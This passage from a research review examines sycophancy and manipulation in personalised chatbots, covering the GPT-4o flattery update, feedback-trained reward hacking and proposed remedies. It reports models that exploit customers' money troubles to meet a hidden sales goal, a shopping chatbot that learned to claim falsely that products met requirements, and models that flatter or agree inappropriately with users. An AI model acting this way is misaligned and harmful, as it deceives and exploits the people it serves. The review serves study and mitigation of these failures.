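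Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or wording and showed signs of regret. The ratings therefore reflected only the harm users had noticed. But they covered whole conversations, and the study can't show how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply.

A system may not need to learn from feedback to exploit someone. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve of them used the customer's distress or money troubles as a reason to accept. Among the nine open models, such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common when the customer said money was tight than when they said it was no issue. GPT-6.1 Sol almost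 never pursued the sales goal. The models were following instructions, so the study shows that they can target a person's weakness but doesn't show that training on approval would lead them to do it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

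OpenAI didn't publish the weight of each signal and called its assessment early, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Before release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then to evaluate it, so a bias towards flattery could pass through both stages.

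The ratings came from many people, so learning from a large pool doesn't remove the fault. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but if most people are slightly more likely to approve of flattery, a larger pool only measures that tendency more precisely. Fine-tuning also increased sycophancy in PRISM-X, with or without a personal component.

Ratings given during use can also reward the wrong behaviour for more mundane reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to get "love" reactions, and it began saying "bye!" more often because people tend to give them at the end of a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same pattern for thumbs-up ratings of another chatbot, whose closing messages often contained flattery.

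Comparisons collected for training seem to have less of this bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices and used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

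| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chatbot comparisons | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement even when the user's moral claim was invalid, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred responses that challenged such claims. The amount of flattery a model learns from pooled preferences therefore depends on who does the choosing and what the developers ask them to judge.

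Williams and colleagues suggest another reason why paid raters are harder to exploit than users. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on people in general.

### What adapting to one person adds

Information about a user can make a model more likely to agree with them inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular fictional person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

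When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. The models also adapted without a profile. They agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14% of messages from people who seemed open to it.

None of these models had learned from the fictional users' approval, so a profile can increase flattery before any feedback loop begins. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models agreed more when they had a memory profile, though Llama 4 Scout did not.

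### Effects over five days

These tests looked at single replies, whereas *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received no background information for one group, summaries of earlier conversations for another, and profiles based on a survey for a third.

As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no clear difference to any of these changes. However, the amount of personal information people shared rose faster in the group whose chatbot had a memory than in the group without personalisation. After the study, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the group without personalisation. The two kinds of personalisation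 can therefore have different effects, although some of these comparisons were exploratory.

Both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first day. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so this may have come from the instruction to personalise rather than from knowledge of the user.

The study provides some evidence against the idea that personalisation quickly makes people attached or dependent. It doesn't test what happened to Bob, because the chatbots were never trained on their users' approval, and five days may be too short for such effects to appear.

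### Limiting what a system may personalise

The simplest remedy is to withhold personal information when it could do harm. In a test of five models, *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching off long-term memory substantially reduced sycophancy, but about 30% of replies still failed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the profile, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for correction. They didn't test such a filter, and it would be hard to apply to questions that call for both personal information and possible correction. For example, someone who asks whether they were right to leave a partner needs a chatbot that knows the circumstances and is willing to disagree.

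Developers could instead personalise an answer's style but not its conclusions. A system can learn that someone likes short replies without adopting their opinions. In a reward-feature model, developers would give agreement the same weight for every user. This works only if training has produced a feature that captures agreement separately from qualities such as warmth.

A developer can also limit how users' approval changes a model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests seeking "love" reactions only among answers that already score highly for helpfulness. The developers in *CharacterFlywheel* stopped training directly on users' reactions and used them only to help rank candidate answers. Neither source tests whether such limits protect a susceptible minority of users.

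### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to collect feedback after users know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, with language models playing the customers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the required resolution. They then had 200 people shop with one version or the other.

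| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both versions, so a developer who measured only that would have seen no reason to prefer either. The version trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Showing customers the outcome removed the benefit of raising false hopes.

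This is good evidence for delayed feedback when a person's goal is fixed and the result is easy to check, but delayed feedback helps much less when the system changes the goal itself. Bob would approve of the conspiracy theories in hindsight, and Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which has the same limitation.

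Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could periodically check in with users and invite them to reflect. But someone still has to decide what to do when a user's considered view differs from what they want in the moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this makes it difficult to train models to promote wellbeing, and concludes that most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations.

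### Letting users correct their profiles

A readable profile lets users find mistaken guesses about themselves. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes software that builds such a profile from what people do on their computers. The paper reports that spam emails had altered some entries, and it proposes asking the user to confirm new information that seems out of character. It doesn't test whether asking for confirmation works or reduces flattery.

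Correcting a profile also doesn't control how the system uses it. Even if an entry accurately records that someone is lonely, a chatbot trained on users' approval could use it to choose what to say. A developer would need to compare answers with and without the entry to see whether it changes the advice as well as the tone.

Giving users control also doesn't settle which of their preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. If she can edit her profile at any time, her present wish always overrides her earlier one. A waiting period before the change takes effect would give her earlier wish some force, but it would also delay her if she had changed her mind for good reasons.
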